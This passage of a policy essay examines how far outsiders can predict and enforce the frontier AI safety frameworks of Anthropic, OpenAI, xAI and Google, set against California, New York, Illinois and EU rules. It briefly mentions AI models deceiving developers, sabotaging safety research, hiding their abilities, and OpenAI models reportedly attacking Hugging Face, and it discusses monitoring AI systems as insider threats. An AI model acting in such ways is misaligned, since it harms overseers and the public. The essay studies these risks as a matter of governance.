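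A forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic did not name the future models in its filing, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date. Zinner points out that forecasts for future models were among the evidence Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from discussing.

Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Its policy already contained plans for this situation, including keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Anthropic had completed another planned measure, its red-teaming goal, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. Preparing early is sensible, but it leaves fewer new measures for the threshold to trigger.

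The Anthropic policy requires a full external review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold through models it expects to build, it is unclear whether any existing model would trigger this requirement.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on 18 November condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as AI that can build itself. The statement also called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. According to Techkoll, the signatories include the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports that critics also accused the company of retreating from its promises on regulation.

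Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, argued that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while privately telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement is their competitive advantage. Much of what he says they told investors was also in the public filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, the event that the safety policy treats as an early warning is also a commercial goal. The criticism gives outsiders a reason to want the response to that warning fixed in advance, though it does not show that Anthropic broke its policy.

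### A training delay that no threshold required

On 30 November, twenty days after Anthropic declared the threshold met, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the large first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

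The policy did not clearly require the delay. Anthropic had given up its fixed pause rule in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive at the time as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei described the company's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the principles he wanted Congress to adopt, which include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He did not present the delay as a result of the narrower rules that had replaced the pause rule.

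In late October, Mowshowitz reasonably concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development unilaterally. Within five weeks, the company had done so to some extent. The delay is fair evidence that executives with wide discretion will sometimes use it to hold back, even just after a stock market listing. The threshold decision may have influenced them, but the policy did not require a delay in response to it.

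Anthropic's delay differs from OpenAI's hold in how it ends. OpenAI restarted its largest run when the training environment met new requirements, which the company had chosen itself but could in principle have failed to meet. Anthropic announced a minimum length for its delay and a month for it to end. It can extend the delay if security and alignment are not good enough by January, and its executives will again have to judge whether they are.

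## Whether outsiders can predict and enforce a framework that rests on judgment

A framework is predictable if an informed outsider can say in advance what a finding will lead to, such as a delayed release or tighter security. It is enforceable if someone can show that the company broke it and can impose a consequence. Anthropic's policy fell short on both counts when the company delayed a training run in November 2026. An outsider who knew the policy thoroughly could not have predicted the delay from it, and could not have accused the company of a breach if the run had gone ahead.

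Outsiders can check some parts of the policy simply by comparing dates. Under version 3.4, a risk report from Anthropic must cover the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days earlier. The August report met that limit exactly and came out just inside the six-month deadline. But readers can't tell from the policy's dates what Anthropic would do if a report found that a risk was high.

### Rules and standards

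Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) separated the two by timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge settles what a standard required after someone has acted. The distinction does not depend on complexity, since a rule can run to several pages.

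A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to use, because everyone bound by a standard has to guess how a judge will read it, and the judge has to work out the answer for each case. If a rule takes $F$ more work to write and saves $s$ each time someone applies it, it takes less work overall once people have applied it more than $F/s$ times. Suppose a good capability test takes 200 extra days of expert work to design and saves 10 days per decision (both figures are invented). It breaks even after 20 decisions. Drivers use a speed limit millions of times, but a frontier developer makes only a handful of major release decisions a year, and several of the tests of 2025 were out of date within months. If total work is the only consideration, standards look like a sensible choice for this field.

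Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly a rule, because a doubling in the pace of AI progress has a definite meaning in advance. But the threshold only requires that Anthropic "expect" the doubling and that it be "plausible" that automation is "substantially" responsible. Whoever makes the decision determines later what those words mean. This is partly why METR could calculate an acceleration of 1.97 without settling whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

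The recommendation attached to the sabotage threshold is entirely a standard, so applying it requires judgment. A developer should make a "strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Two developers with the same evidence could disagree about whether they had such an argument without either misreading the text.

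Courts routinely apply standards that rest on judgment. In a negligence case, a judge decides what was reasonable and gives reasons that later defendants can read, so the standard gradually becomes more like a rule. The usual argument for standards assumes that someone other than the defendant decides what they mean. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own executives judge its argument, and nothing obliges them to decide the next case the same way.

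A precise rule may do little better than one that rests on judgment if no outsider can enforce it. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, xAI once had about the plainest rule in any framework. It could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing this rule, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Anyone could compare that score with the threshold, but nobody had the power to act. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. This may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect from a company working towards a cut-off.

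### What the laws make binding

A law could impose four duties on a developer: to publish a framework, to follow it, to avoid false statements about it, and to make sure the result is safe. A company with a weak framework could meet all but the last.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the earliest of the American laws and has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Each company must write, publish and comply with a framework on ten topics, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors. It must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but it decides the content and chooses its own thresholds. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

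SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception does not cover breaches of the framework itself, so it does not protect a company that breaks a promise because it honestly misread it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

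The ban on misleading statements could matter a lot for written risk arguments, because a long report contains many claims that may turn out to be false. When Anthropic listed its filters among its protections in February 2026, it did not know that they were off for contractors, so the good-faith part of the exception would probably apply. It is less clear whether making the claim without checking every route was reasonable. Until a court rules on such a case, companies can't tell how thoroughly they have to check what they write.

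New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought it close to California's law. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics, which gives a prosecutor a slightly stronger basis for a case than California's wording does. The developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules on what companies must report or publish, so New York could respond to frameworks that lack detail without passing another law.

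Illinois added an audit requirement in a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028 and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, where it deviated, and how well its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

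The audit covers a whole section of the Illinois law, and that section bans misleading statements, as California's law does. An auditor may therefore have to consider both whether staff followed the procedures and whether the company's claims about risk are true.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safe outcome. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond industry practice at the time.

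A company that signs the Code must define how much systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models) it will accept, and justify the criteria. It must set out tiers of risk, describe the protections each tier would need, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Before putting a model on the market, it must assess the risks in full and, if they are not acceptable, add protections and assess the risks again. The Code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company policies, requires a company to decide whether to develop, release or use a model according to whether it deems the risks acceptable.

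The company still chooses the criteria. But it must give the European AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and submit a report on each model, so officials can ask why it chose those criteria. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must also publish summaries of these documents and have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

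| | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2028 | EU Code, for signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes | Summary for the public, full text for the AI Office |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a regular review of any lapses |
| Reach a safe outcome | No | No | No | Go ahead only if the risk meets the company's own criteria |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit | AI Office and independent evaluators |
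| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Journalists will be able to check after that date whether each company has an auditor. But minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, and a company that misses a deadline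 will not have broken the law, because the commitments are voluntary.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law when the law was only weeks old. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, because the company could not rule out that it had reached the threshold. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

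OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

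So the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a sentence contained one extra condition, which is a much narrower question than whether an argument is strong. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's reply also has a weakness, because the company set a different burden of proof for each condition. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out the capability, but it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy because proxy tests had not demonstrated the ability and its staff and Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing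 tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to both conditions, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days if the clarification materially changed the framework, but not if it only explained what the framework already meant. To know whether this requirement applied, someone has to decide what the original sentence meant.

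The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The matter was evidently still unsettled five months after the accusation. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

Precise wording helped in this case, because an outsider with no special access could point to the model, the clause and the missing safeguard. But it achieved little by itself, because nobody had the job of settling what the clause meant before OpenAI released the model, and OpenAI could announce the meaning of its own clause afterwards. In that situation, an ambiguous rule works much like a standard, and the developer judges whether it has complied.

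### Separate documents for the law

A company that is liable for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. If it promises to run two named safeguards on every High model, leaving one out is a violation, but the same omission may not violate a promise to keep "appropriate" safeguards.

A company can make detailed promises and avoid the liability by writing two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding mitigations attached to them. The detailed promises stay in the policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. OpenAI divided its documents similarly in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework and noted that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements.

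Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping separate documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. In SB 53, the term means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A company that wants its main policy to concentrate on the worst dangers has to cover the rest in a separate document. OpenAI's document came out three months after the Midas Project's accusation, but it also covers European requirements, so the timing shows little about the company's motive.

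It is also unclear how much a second document protects a company. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, so a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy counts too. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic described a filter in a risk report while knowing that the filter was off, having a sparse compliance framework would not be a defence.

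The fines are too small to explain much of this behaviour. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation in California would cost the company less than half an hour's revenue. Compliance can cost far more, so a company that cared only about fines would pay them instead. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said better security for training and testing its models had taken "substantial engineering work".

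An official finding that a company broke a safety law would probably hurt it more, by damaging its reputation with customers and governments. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its shareholders can also sue over misleading statements that affect the share price, whereas only the attorneys general can seek penalties under the three state laws.

### Discretion against fixed rules

The main complaint about discretion is that it hides breaches and gives the developer the benefit of every doubt. Google's framework, for example, says that it evaluates a model again after an update that brings a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said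 that the existing ones applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

A score that more than doubles looks material on any ordinary reading, so outsiders can identify some clear cases even under a vague standard. But most of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 were closer calls, and the company could defend several different answers.

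Fixed rules have their own problems. Companies can aim for a score just below the cut-off or rewrite a rule that has become inconvenient, and tests go out of date. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Williams and Freund see a similar danger in keeping a promise to pause alongside an escape clause. A company that wanted to use the clause would have a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it was not.

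The old rules may also have been less predictable than they looked. A reader who took Anthropic's 2023 policy literally would have expected the company to pause if its protections fell behind. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing would not tolerate the cost. Anthropic still has a policy, but it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, so their argument about incentives was a better guide to its behavior than the policy's text. Outsiders can predict more from a modest commitment if the company keeps it than from a strict one it abandons.

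The best argument for relying on judgment is that a company has to give reasons, which others can challenge. METR's reviews have led Anthropic to correct claims, revise arguments and publish its disagreements with outsiders. Under the old design, a reviewer could dispute little besides a score. But a company has to change a decision only if someone can force it to, and METR can't stop a release. METR can embarrass a company for making a bad argument, but this works best when the company cares what METR thinks.

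Together, these arguments suggest that the move to judgment made it somewhat harder for outsiders to predict what a company will do with a dangerous model. Enforceability declined less, since nobody could enforce the earlier thresholds either. The laws of 2026 to 2028 make procedures and statements of fact more enforceable than ever before, but most of these laws barely affect the decision to release a model.

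### Possible repairs

Lawmakers have gone further with procedural audits than with any other remedy. These audits suit failures like the contractor filters, because an auditor who examines internal controls can check whether a protection runs where the company says it does. Gallagher objects that an audit achieves little if the standard is weak. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. Gallagher is right about release decisions but too pessimistic about how well audits can establish facts. An audit that only checked which filters were on would have improved Anthropic's February risk report.

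Auditors also need to be independent in practice. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the company still chooses its auditor and may choose another the next year. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and losing one client could be serious because there are so few frontier developers. A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and collecting their fees from the companies.

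Another remedy is to put evaluators inside the companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

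An embedded evaluator can find out whether a statement is true before the company relies on it, which a reviewer who has only the report cannot do. The evaluator could also see a forecast or a disputed reading of a policy months before it appears in a public document. Embedded evaluators have less power than bank examiners, though. A bank examiner works for the state, which can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR's staff can only advise and publish, and they need the company's consent to stay. People who work alongside a company's staff every day may also come to share their assumptions, so a reviewer without those ties remains useful.

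A less demanding fix would make judgments easier to predict. For each verdict, a company could state in advance what evidence would change it and what the company would do then. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists some such circumstances but attaches no particular safeguard to them. A company could make a stronger commitment, for example that if regular test requests show the filters have been off on any route for more than a day, it will raise its rating for biological weapons and close that route until it has reviewed the traffic.

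This would bring back the if-then rule in a form that lasts one reporting period. Staff would write it for models they had already tested, so it would be easier to get right than a threshold for models nobody has built, and it would have less time to go out of date. But a company takes on more legal risk by being precise, the same problem that led to the separate compliance documents. Lawmakers could offset this risk by reducing penalties for companies that set specific conditions and promptly report their own breaches. The EU Code already does something similar by letting signatories report serious incidents without admitting wrongdoing.

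Even with these repairs, nobody would have the job of judging developers' arguments, a role Anthropic itself would like outside bodies to take. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's lack of specific requirements is arguably a strength. But a regulator can judge an argument without first writing a technical rulebook. As its decisions accumulated, developers would learn from them what "strong" means.

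Gallagher suggests borrowing the way accounting standards are set. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a specialist non-profit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the accounting standards, so companies do not write the standards their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed a more competitive version for AI. Governments would set the outcomes they want, and licensed private regulators would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition might produce better methods, but developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw regulators' licences.

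Whoever takes the role would need enough experts to follow a 186-page risk report, access to the redacted evidence, and the power to decide before a release. The European AI Office partly meets these requirements. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Illinois's law lets a company comply by following federal requirements instead, but only if they include independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.
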